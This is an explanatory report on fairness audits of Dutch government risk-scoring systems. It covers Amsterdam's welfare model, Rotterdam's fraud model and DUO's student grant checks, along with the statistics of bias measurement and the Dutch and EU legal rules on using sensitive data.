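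Lighthouse Reports gives the results by nationality as percentages precise enough to suggest how many people were in each group. The smallest non-Dutch group that reproduces all four figures has 345 applicants, of whom the model flagged 183, including 61 wrongly. The smallest Dutch group that does so has 1,599 applicants, of whom the model flagged 553, including 219 wrongly. The intervals below use these inferred counts.

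| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | 18.5 (12.7 to 24.2) |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | 18.0 (9.3 to 26.8) |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | 4.0 (−0.4 to 8.3) |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | −6.3 (−14.2 to 1.7) |

The gaps in the first two rows are far too large to be due to chance. The gap in the false positive share, which the city set out to close, is borderline significant. Larger groups with the same proportions would fit the percentages equally well, and with 690 non-Dutch applicants the interval for that gap would exclude zero. A Dutch group of 876 would reproduce every figure except for the last digit of one, and would make the intervals slightly wider.

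The counts also show that the tested applications were unusual. Reviewers judged about half of them worth investigating, while caseworkers under the old process had flagged around 7% of beneficiaries. Either the city had not tested an ordinary year's intake, or its reviewers were about seven times as likely as its caseworkers to flag an application. In both cases, the test population resembled the training data more than it resembled the people Smart Check would soon score.

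Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

Amsterdam also ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of the first model's pattern. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace.

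### Why the false positive share

The city started from the burden that an investigation places on people who have done nothing wrong, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this metric measured the model's efficiency and showed too little about the model's effect on vulnerable groups.

However, two groups can have equal false positive shares while honest people in the group that investigators consider riskier are more likely to be wrongly flagged. In the test, about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones had nothing worth investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each whole group, it would flag 37% of the honest non-Dutch applicants and 28% of the honest Dutch ones.

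The measure would be easier to defend if the investigators' judgements were reliable. If prejudice had made caseworkers too quick to see problems in non-Dutch applications, the measure would allow honest non-Dutch people to be flagged more often.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the first model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had been worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

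A common way to choose such weights is to take each combination of nationality and outcome and divide the number of cases expected if the two were unrelated by the actual number. Suppose 1,000 training cases include 400 people with a non-Western nationality and 600 with a Western one, and that 60% of the first group and 45% of the second are worth investigating. Overall, 51% of the cases are worth investigating.

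| Training cases | Number | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |

After weighting, the share worth investigating is 51% in both groups. A feature that predicted past investigations mainly because it was more common among people with a non-Western nationality loses most of its influence, and the model can score people without using their nationality.

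After reweighting, the false positive share in the pre-pilot data was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. This would be expected if the groups' base rates really differed, because a reweighted model flags fewer people in the riskier group, and those it still flags are the clearest cases. The gap between parents and other applicants also widened. The city had not corrected for parenthood, and later said that its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

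Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, or to those in particular postcodes. The city tested one characteristic at a time, so its results could not show whether this happened.

### The pilot

The city then piloted the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's register.

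The model flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved one. The gender and nationality gaps had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Parents were again more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

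In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official responsible for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the pilot, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than staff do. Both claims date from before the pilot, and the pilot's results did not support either of them.

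Accounts of the pilot also differ on the caseworkers' role. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced them, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model. According to the register, one official checked the flagged applications, while others handled the rest and could send suspicious ones for investigation. If the register is right, the city learned of cases the model missed only when an official happened to notice them.

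### Chance, the threshold or the population

An exact confidence interval for the pilot's gaps requires the number of people in each group and the number wrongly flagged. The two articles report a total of nearly 1,600 applications and the 22% figure for women, and they describe the Dutch gap as substantial. The reporters' full tables are in an online repository. Without the group counts, nobody can tell whether a particular gap was statistically significant, but the total shows roughly how precise the pilot could have been.

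If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from 0.92 to 1.61, which includes 1, meaning no difference. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of men and the ratio stayed the same, the interval would run from 1.01 to 1.47. The gap would be distinguishable from chance only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of men, whereas the first model wrongly flagged about 14% of all applicants in the pre-pilot. The gap for women is also one of the most striking among eight overlapping characteristics, which makes it more likely to be due to chance.

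If 400 of the applicants were non-Dutch and the false positive share was about 15%, a perfectly fair model would often show a gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants of up to four percentage points in either direction. This is as large as the pre-pilot gap that had worried the city. A reversal of two or three points could therefore easily be due to chance, but one of eight or ten would be hard to explain that way.

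Correcting a noisy gap can also reverse it. If the true gap in the pre-pilot had been two points and chance had added another two, a correction that removed all four would have left a two-point gap against Dutch applicants. The city would not have detected this by checking the reweighted model on the same pre-pilot data, because those data contained the same chance error. It would have needed a second set of applications that had not been used in the correction.

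The 0.56 threshold probably explains why the number of investigations rose. About half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, so a score of 0.56 meant slightly better than even odds. If 7% of live applications were worth investigating, and nothing else differed, the same score would mean a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of being worth investigating, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. The true rate might have been above 7%, since caseworkers miss things, and the best threshold would then be lower. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, and notes that raising it would have been easy.

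A low threshold doesn't by itself explain why Dutch applicants fared worse. It raises the false positive share of every group, and the size of each group's increase depends on how many of its honest members score just above 0.56. An auditor could check this quickly by using the pilot scores to recompute the gap between groups at several thresholds.

A fall in the base rate, the simplest kind of population change, would produce a gap in the opposite direction from the one the pilot found. In the example where the model wrongly flags 15% of all applicants in each group, it flags 37% of honest non-Dutch applicants and 28% of honest Dutch ones. If these error rates stayed the same while the base rate in both groups fell to 7%, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged would rise to about 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. If a population change caused the reversal, it must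 therefore have been of another kind. For example, Dutch applicants in 2023 may have had more assets or a more complicated housing history than those in 2021, but the city published no comparison of the two years' applicants.

The people reviewing the flags also changed. In the pre-pilot, experts re-examined flags knowing that their decisions had no consequences, while in the pilot, enforcement officers decided whether to start real investigations. A flag counts as a false positive when the reviewer rejects it, so if officers took flags on Dutch applicants less seriously, the Dutch false positive share would have risen without any change in the model.

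Chance could therefore explain the women's gap and some of the reversal by nationality. The low threshold could explain most of the extra investigations. The rest may come from overcorrection, different applicants or different judges, and a single summer of data isn't enough to separate these causes.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months. He complained that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but with 1,600 applications no model could have met that standard reliably. In an equivalence test with a five-point limit, 400 non-Dutch applicants and a 15% false positive share, a model with no gap at all would pass only a little more than half the time. Another year at the same pace would have added roughly 5,000 to 6,400 applications, enough for a fair model to pass almost every time. It would also have wrongly flagged perhaps 700 to 1,000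 people. The city could have avoided most of that harm by returning to the pre-pilot's design and scoring current applications without acting on the scores.

### Running the reporters' tests at city hall

European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing records of individual applicants, so the reporters had the model and its code but not the data they needed to see whom it had wrongly flagged. They wrote their own tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real records and returned only totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes this as the first such arrangement that Lighthouse knows of.

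The city returned counts of right and wrong flags and non-flags for eight characteristics: sex, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. It did this for three sets of data (training and test, pre-pilot, and pilot) and for the model before and after reweighting. The reporters could then compute any fairness measure, including those the city had rejected, which is how they found the growing gap in the false discovery rate.

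But each table covered only one characteristic, so the reporters couldn't examine combinations such as non-Dutch mothers, or test whether a gap between men and women was really a gap between parents and non-parents. They also couldn't check the records for errors. For each new question, they had to ask the city to run another analysis, which took a lot of time.

The arrangement also relied on the city's honesty. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that officials had altered any numbers, and its results largely matched the city's internal reports. It was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. Officials could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and their figures for the reweighted model differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions were substantively the same, but the pre-pilot gap between Dutch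 and non-Dutch applicants was only four points, so even small discrepancies matter when judging how well reweighting worked.

An agency that wants to allow audits of this kind should store a fixed copy of the data, the split and the model at each stage. The auditor can also check that totals match across breakdowns. For example, the counts of men and women must add up to the same total as the counts of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the same holds for the number of flags. These checks would catch careless mistakes but not a careful forgery.

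### Rotterdam's training data

Rotterdam's model was bigger and cruder than Amsterdam's. The city built it with the consulting firm Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people already receiving welfare. Those with the highest scores, usually 1,000 or more a year, could be investigated. The version used in 2020 and 2021 combined 500 decision trees and 315 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood and language skills. According to the Pulitzer Center, the variables excluded ethnicity and place of birth but included caseworkers' subjective notes, such as a comment that a woman's clothing and makeup were unsuitable for a job application.

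The city trained this version on 12,707 past investigations, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. About half had found something unlawful, including unintentional mistakes, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The investigations came from random checks, anonymous tips and themed campaigns, such as one covering every young man on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports, which published a reconstruction of the model in 2023, points out that if tips uncover more fraud than campaigns and more often concern women, the model will learn to associate women with fraud.

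People under 27 made up 6.93% of welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but the actual one contained 52. Age was still the most important variable in the model, with nearly three times the influence of the next one, and younger people got higher scores. If those 52 people had been a random sample and half had broken a rule, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 36% to 64%. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

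An earlier version had the same problem with a different group. Gemeente Rotterdam's draft report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), compares the 25,926 people in that version's training set with all 36,764 welfare recipients. Cost-sharers, who receive a lower benefit because they live with other adults, made up 10.6% of recipients but 2.0% of the training set. Among the 151 high scorers the city investigated in its pilot, 56% were cost-sharers. On these figures, cost-sharers were about eleven times as likely as other recipients to be among those 151.

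The city's training records included few people whose benefit is lowered by the rule that took effect in 2015, probably because the records went back to 2007 and most of them predated the rule. The draft report warned more generally that the population changes every year as new kinds of fraud appear and working methods change, and that a model built on historical data can never fully represent it.

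### A pilot that tested the hit rate

Before fully adopting its model, Rotterdam ran a better-designed trial than Amsterdam did. In 2017 it drew one random sample from the 1,000 people with the highest scores and another from all recipients, then mixed the two. Investigators examined everyone selected without knowing which sample a person came from.

Of the 151 high scorers, 40.4% had their benefit stopped or had to repay money, compared with 30.7% of the 101 people chosen at random. The city reported a p-value of 0.13. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the model could have been no better than random selection or much better. The difference was clearer for stopped benefits alone, at 22.5% against 8.9%, with a p-value below 0.01. The project team concluded that the pilot had succeeded.

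The trial was too small from the start. The team had recommended at least 300 investigations, and a steering group cut this to 250 because investigators had too little time. The city would have needed about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40%, and the trial it ran had less than a 40% chance.

The repayment rate also differed between random samples. Investigators ordered repayments from 13% of the 771 people in an earlier random sample, but from 25% of the 101 people in the pilot's random group, a rise unlikely to be due to chance. The city suggested that the cause might be an increase in cost-sharers or a change in how investigators made decisions. Either would mean that the earlier base rate was out of date by the time of the pilot.

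The model also looked worse than its hit rates suggest because of who dropped out before the investigations began. Of the 700 people on the original lists, 242 did, many because they no longer received welfare. This was partly because an error had left the data half a year old. But 8% of the high scorers had left welfare for work or study, compared with 3% of the random group, and the team thought the model might unintentionally be predicting who was about to find a job. If so, the city would have investigated people for fraud when it wanted to encourage them.

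The trial measured how often the model was right but didn't compare error rates between groups. Rotterdam's code contained a script that checked whether people of a given sex, age, district or relationship status were overrepresented among the top 10% of scores. The city's handbook for data scientists didn't mention the script, and the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it.

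The draft report came close to such a test but didn't draw the conclusion. It lists the average age of high scorers as 34.7, compared with 46.2 for all recipients, and the share of women as 43.7%, compared with 53.4%. It presents these figures as describing whom the city had investigated, partly to check that the model was selecting a desirable group, but doesn't explain what would make a group undesirable.

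### What outsiders found in Rotterdam

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the model in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie*. It looked at how the city governed its algorithms and did not measure gaps between groups. It found that nobody could trace the city's choices on ethical questions, and that recipients could not find out how the algorithm had contributed to an invitation for investigation. It warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the city had taken too few precautions against this. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations.

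The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that Rotterdam said it critically examined each variable for discrimination, but that the audit office had found the records of those checks inadequate. The city paused the model later in 2021. It told Lighthouse Reports that internal assessments had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the selection of variables four times. A follow-up by the audit office was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

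Reporters got the model file for the 2023 reconstruction after months of negotiation. Rotterdam refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but the chart files also contained the underlying records, without names. The reporters didn't have the outcome of any investigation.

One test measured who gets flagged by scoring the training records as they were and comparing groups' shares of the top 10% of scores. Another measured how a single characteristic affects the scores by copying all the records, changing that characteristic, and scoring everyone again. For gender, everybody was a man in one copy and a woman in the other, with all other variables unchanged.

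Comparing groups in the actual records and changing one characteristic at a time can give very different results. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among the top scores as in the records overall. But when the reporters changed only parenthood, people with one child were overrepresented by a factor of just 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. When they changed everyone's record from speaking Dutch well to struggling with it, a high score became 2.2 times as likely. When they changed only sex, a high score was 1.25 times as likely for women as for men.

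That last result can be right even though the city's own report found women underrepresented among the high scorers. The report describes a version from 2017, the reporters tested the one from 2020 and 2021, and about 30% of the variables had changed between an early version and the last. Men on welfare may also have had other characteristics that raised their scores. In the reporters' artificial copy of the data, men were slightly more likely to be flagged overall, although being a woman raised the score when nothing else changed. The effect of changing only sex is relevant to whether the model used sex directly as a criterion, while the overall flagging rates are the starting point for assessing indirect discrimination.

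The reporters also changed several characteristics at once. When they edited every record to describe a migrant mother, more than 26% of the records passed the threshold, over five times as many as when they edited every record to describe a single Dutch man. This measures the combined effect of the variables in the model, not how often the city flagged real migrant mothers. Changing only some variables can also create profiles that rarely exist, such as people over 60 with young children.

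The threshold is uncertain too. The reporters took it from the training data, where scores were higher than among ordinary recipients. With an estimate of the threshold the city would have used, nearly half of the migrant mother records would have counted as high risk. The reporters also had no outcomes, so they couldn't calculate error rates or tell whether the model flagged honest young people or parents more often than other honest people. Totals like Amsterdam's would have let them check this for any one characteristic, but not see how the characteristics combine.

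Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and agreed that Dutch language skills were an unacceptable proxy for migration background. The city was building a replacement model at the time, which it promised would be transparent and free of any appearance of bias. It declined to share details of the new model.

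## Student grant checks and missing data on ethnic origin

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, had no data on its students' origins, whereas Amsterdam had applicants' nationality on file and could compare them by it. From 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk score to decide whose living situation to check, and it never measured how the score affected students from migrant families.

### How the score worked

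Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a higher grant. Some claimed it while still living at home, so DUO sent inspectors to the addresses they had registered. The score that ranked students for these visits involved no machine learning:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance to parents + adjustment).

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education (MBO 1-2), 1.1 for the higher vocational levels (MBO 3-4), 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those living closer to their parents got more points. The adjustment added up to 30 points for certain mismatches between DUO's records and the municipal register. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, published the full table of points,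 which gives these scores when the adjustment is zero:

| Student | Points | Factor | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18, MBO 1-2, 500 metres from parents | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | Very high |
| Age 22, MBO 3-4, 3 km away | 65 | 1.1 | 72 | High |
| Age 22, university, 3 km away | 65 | 0.8 | 52 | Medium |
| Age 22, university, 60 km away | 15 | 0.8 | 12 | Very low |

Scores of 60 or more counted as high risk. If DUO didn't know how far away the parents lived, the student scored zero and went into an "unknown" category.

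The criteria came mostly from the experience and common sense of officials who met in workshops in 2010. DUO based the weights on data about 934 students, but no record survives of how it chose them. These details come from *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an audit that DUO commissioned from the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit after journalists reported on the checks. Lawyers had told the journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had defended against DUO had a migration background.

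The score only ranked students. An official who could see the students' names then went down each region's list and chose by hand whom to visit. The instructions excluded student houses and drew attention to students registered with relatives or close to their parents, so distance from the parents affected both the score and the choice of visits. In 2014 students in the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

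### Group totals from Statistics Netherlands

DUO asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, to link its student records to data on where students and their parents were born. The office delivered the results in May 2024 as counts for 1,401 groups of students, not as individual records. A student was classed as having a non-European migration background if they or a parent had been born outside Europe. Students whose grandparents had immigrated counted as Dutch, so the audit could not show how the checks affected them.

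To protect privacy, the office rounded every count to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. This hardly matters for a group of thousands. If the office reports 200 non-European students out of 400, the true share is between 48% and 52%. If it reports 20 out of 40, the true share could be anywhere from 34% to 69%. If it withholds the number of non-European students in a group of about 40, their share could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter.

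Some groups in the audit were small. In 2019 officials selected about 40 students from the "unknown" category, and the published share with a non-European background was 75%, or 30 of the 40. After allowing for rounding, the true share could be between 57% and 97%.

The auditors also received counts for all 180 combinations of education, age and distance. In 2014 the average combination contained nearly 1,400 grant recipients, which was plenty to compare their origins. But the tables did not break down the visits by these combinations. If they had, each combination would have contained about 18 selected students on average, or six in each of three origin groups, and the office would have had to withhold many of the numbers. The tables also left out sex, so the audit could not examine women with a non-European background separately.

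Linking data through a statistics office therefore suits a question about one large group. As with the tests at Amsterdam's city hall, each new combination requires another request.

### What the totals showed

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analysed these counts. The ratios in the table compare students with a non-European background to students of Dutch origin.

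| | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant recipients | 248,650 | 50,230 |
| Share with a non-European background | 22% | 39% |
| Ratio of high-risk labels | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Ratio of selection for a visit | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Same ratio, high-risk students only | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Same ratio, low-risk students only | 1.8 | 4.2 |

In 2014 officials selected more than 3% of students with a non-European background for checks, compared with about 0.5% of Dutch students. With so many students, the gap is more than 30 standard errors. The auditors did no significance tests because the counts covered every student. Omitting the tests is reasonable for describing what DUO did in 2014, but the size of a gap in a category of 40 students still depends heavily on chance.

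The hand selection contributed more to the gap than the score did, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of the problem. The published counts imply that if officials had visited students of every origin at the same rate within each risk level, students with a non-European background would have been roughly twice as likely as other students to get a visit, instead of six times as likely. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and it notes that the work instructions could have produced the difference. It did not investigate which explanation was right.

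The ratio of 0.9 for 2019 is misleading. That year, about 41% of students with a non-European background were in the "unknown" category, often because they were refugees or other immigrants whose parents' address DUO did not have. Students in this category could not be labeled high-risk, so they lowered the group's rate. Among students who received a score, 48% of those with a non-European background were high-risk, compared with 34% of everyone else. The disparity had shrunk since 2014, when the figures were 37% and 16%, but it had not reversed.

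The population had also changed, because from 2015 only students starting vocational education could get the grant, and university students who already had it were gradually leaving the scheme. Combining the two years would give a selection ratio of about 5.5 against all other students. That ratio describes neither year and mostly reflects 2014, which had five times as many students as 2019. Holstege and colleagues analysed the years separately for this reason. The government reintroduced the basic grant for all students in 2023, so the 2019 figures are a poor guide to the people DUO would check now.

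### Outcomes for 3,179 students

In 2014 DUO had outcomes for at most the 3,179 students whom officials had selected, about 1.3% of recipients. Algorithm Audit gives results for 2,810 visits. The other visits probably could not take place, an outcome that Statistics Netherlands recorded separately.

Inspectors found misuse in 1,240 cases, and 86% of those students had a non-European background. The two groups fare very differently on two measures of error:

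| 2014 | Non-European background | All other students |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that found nothing, as a share of visits | 40% | 83% |
| Visits that found nothing, as a share of the whole group | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The first row shows the false discovery rate, by which the checks look harsher on other students. The second shows the false positive share, the measure Amsterdam chose, which was three times as high for students with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit emphasised the second. It warned that DUO had checked one group more closely and so found more misuse there, an example of the selective labels problem.

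The 83% also doesn't prove that misuse was more common among students with a non-European background. Inspectors sometimes relied on a few conversations with neighbours, and DUO lost one in four of the court cases students brought, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*. If inspectors needed less evidence to decide against one group, both rows of the table would understate wrongful visits to that group.

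Random checks could have shown how common misuse was, but DUO made very few. In 2014 it checked 387 randomly chosen students and found misuse by about 14 of them (3.6%). About 85 of the 387 would have had a non-European background. If three of those 85 had misused the grant, the 95% interval for the group's rate would run from about 1% to 10%. Algorithm Audit called the sample too small to compare misuse rates by background.

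### Apology and repayment

The government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, before it had the figures on ethnic origin. It relied on a study by the consulting firm PwC, which had used migration statistics by postcode. After receiving the new counts, the education minister wrote to parliament that the bias seemed stronger than PwC's study had suggested, though the methods were not directly comparable (Ministerie van OCW, 2024).

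In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, because DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully. DUO's *Stand van de uitvoering OCW 2026* (2026) describes the agency's preparations, which included analysing about 10,000 files. Repayments began in September 2025.

In a letter of April 2026, the education ministry separately accepts that the state is liable for damages (Ministerie van OCW, 2026). It will offer €500 each to about 12,000 students who had a visit but no penalty, and €2,000 each plus interest to about 10,000 who had a penalty. Those with a penalty can ask for an individual assessment instead. The ministry expects to spend €80 million, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030. It accepts that some of the money will go to students who were living with their parents,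 since DUO's evidence against them was also unlawful.

### Searching for groups without knowing origin

Most agencies can't ask a statistics office to link their records whenever they want to test a model. Holstege and colleagues instead used the DUO data to try a method that needs no data on origin and looks for groups that the algorithm treats differently. They then compared the groups it found with the counts from Statistics Netherlands.

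The analysis excluded the 34,050 students in the "unknown" category, leaving 214,599 for 2014. It used 80% of these students to search for groups and the other 20% for testing. The measure was the share of students labeled high-risk, because outcomes existed for so few people.

The program starts with all students in one cluster. At each step, it picks the cluster whose labels have the highest standard deviation, which is the one with a high-risk rate closest to 50%, and splits it in two using k-modes, a clustering method for categorical data. K-modes describes each half by its most common education type, age band and distance, and places each student in the half that matches more of their characteristics. The program keeps the split only if both halves are large enough, then moves on to the next cluster.

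The researchers tried minimum cluster sizes of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students. They kept the one that best separated the clusters while leaving little variation inside them. They then assigned the students they had set aside to the clusters and compared each cluster's high-risk rate with the rate among all other students, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of clusters.

Searching and testing must use separate data because the program looks for groups with different rates and will find some by chance, even if the algorithm treats everyone alike. In simulations with 1,000 records and no true differences, clusters differed substantially in the data used to find them but not in new data. Without the Bonferroni correction, the false alarm rate was far above 5%.

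The search ended with three clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Labeled high-risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

Cluster 1 contained only university students, most of them living far from their parents. Cluster 3 had more vocational students and more students living near their parents. The researchers estimated the last row from the origin counts for each combination of education, age and distance. Because every student with the same combination falls into the same cluster, only rounding and withheld counts can distort the estimate much.

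Estimates based on the clusters get the direction of the disparity right but understate its size. If students of every origin within a cluster had the same chance of a high-risk label, about 28% of those with a non-European background would have been high-risk, compared with 18% of others. The actual figures were 37% and 16%, so the clusters account for a little under half of the gap.

The test was also fairly easy. The program grouped students by the same three characteristics that DUO used to calculate the score, so the clusters partly reproduced DUO's formula. The points table already showed that vocational students living near their parents scored higher. But the auditors needed to know that many of those students had a non-European background, and that information came from Statistics Netherlands. The researchers say that the tool can't establish discrimination and should serve as a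 starting point for human experts.

Statistical significance adds little here. The researchers' simulations show that when clusters are compared on a model's own predictions, they can differ significantly even if the predicted outcome is equally common in all of them, because the model and the clusters use the same characteristics. The DUO test set was also so large that even the two-point gap between cluster 2 (18.9% high-risk) and everyone else (20.8%) had a p-value of about two in a million.

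### Why clustering misses small groups

The researchers required each cluster to have at least 5,000 students, or about 2% of the population. Suppose DUO's formula had labeled half of a group of 300 students high-risk, and all 300 were in cluster 1, where it labeled about 3% of students high-risk. The group would raise the cluster's rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and it would be too small to get a cluster of its own.

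Lowering the minimum helps only if there are enough people to test the smaller clusters. Amsterdam's pilot had about 1,600 applications, so setting aside 20% would leave 320 for testing, or 64 in each of five equal clusters. If the model flagged 10% of everyone else, it would have to flag about 31% of a cluster for the corrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that the cluster matches the real group exactly. If only half of the cluster belonged to the group, the model would have to flag about 52% of the group's members.

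Clusters can also change with the settings. In an earlier run by Algorithm Audit, with a minimum of 25,000 students per cluster, the highest-risk cluster contained 27,196 students, all in MBO 3-4. It included no MBO 1-2 students, although they had the highest education factor and 63% of them had a non-European background. One likely reason is that k-modes treats education types as unrelated categories, so it doesn't account for the similarity between MBO 1-2 and MBO 3-4. On the 2019 data, the method found only two clusters, with high-risk rates of 17% and 46%.

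An agency with hundreds of thousands of records and no idea where to look could use the method to decide what to investigate first. If the method finds no suspicious clusters, the agency learns almost nothing about small groups.

### Other ways to estimate origin

Before the linked counts arrived, investigators had to make do with substitutes, and each adds its own error.

Surnames are the cheapest way to estimate ethnic origin when it is not recorded. Suppose group B makes up 20% of claimants, and a model flags 15% of group B and 10% of group A. A method that guesses origin from surnames recognises 80% of group B but also puts 10% of group A in it. A third of the people it labels as group B are actually in group A. The measured flag rate is therefore 13.3% for people labelled as group B and 10.3% for everyone else, which shrinks the gap from five percentage points to three. An audit that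 relies on these guesses needs between two and three times as many people to detect the gap.

That calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the flags. At DUO, officials could see names when they chose whom to visit. If they had chosen students with foreign-sounding names more often, students recognisable by surname would have had more visits than the rest of their group, and a surname method would have exaggerated the gap.

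Address data have a different weakness, which is that they don't show the origin of the individual students officials visited. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 students each, and 10% of students in the first and 50% in the second have a migration background. In both places, officials visit 6% of the students with a migration background and 1% of the others. If an auditor knows only each neighbourhood's makeup and divides its visits between the groups in proportion, the estimated rates are 3.2% and 2.2%, a ratio of 1.4 instead of the true 6. Comparing the neighbourhoods' overall visit rates would give the right ratio here, but only because officials visited each group at the same rate in both. Algorithm Audit refused to estimate origin from postcodes because it considered the method unsound.

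Asking people their ethnic origin in a survey is better than guessing it, but some won't answer. Suppose that 60% of claimants reply, except among flagged people in group B, where only 30% do. Group B's true flag rate of 15% then appears as 8%, lower than group A's 10%. British officials set a minimum response rate of 70% for such data, which limits this error but doesn't remove it, since people who don't reply can differ from those who do.

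A trusted third party such as Statistics Netherlands avoids most of these problems because it links records for everyone. However, it still has to use official categories such as a parent's country of birth, which is not the same as ethnic origin. The privacy protection that makes this arrangement acceptable also removes much of the information about small groups.

### When an agency may use sensitive data

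Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent, a substantial public interest laid down in law, and statistical purposes with a legal basis and safeguards. Article 9 does not cover age and sex, which is one reason audits report them more often than ethnic origin.

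The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data in exceptional cases, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and providers are those who develop a system or have it developed. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed the data, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

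The allowance has large gaps. It doesn't clearly cover an agency that uses a system someone else built, and the ban on sharing keeps the data from an outside auditor. The allowance probably would not have covered DUO's score, because the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the allowance to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, so an agency has to check which text is in force on the day it processes the data. Holstege and colleagues note that lawyers are still unsure how the Act and the GDPR fit together.

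The arrangement with Statistics Netherlands did not depend on the AI Act. The statistics office handled the sensitive data, and DUO and its auditors saw only totals. For an agency with a simple scoring rule, this arrangement is still safer.

### The Dutch test for risk profiles

In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a framework for deciding when risk profiles discriminate. Algorithm Audit cites it alongside a ruling by the country's highest social security court, which allows risk profiles under certain conditions. The distinctions a profile draws must be suitable, necessary and proportionate.

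Suitability is partly a statistical question, since a criterion that doesn't predict misuse can't help to find it. In the random samples, students' age had no detectable link with misuse. Education type had one in 2014 but not in 2017, when the sample apparently contained only vocational students. Three distance categories were consistently linked with misuse, including living within a kilometre of one's parents. The samples contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, so they could easily have missed real differences. However, the agency has to justify its criteria, so weak evidence counts against the profile.

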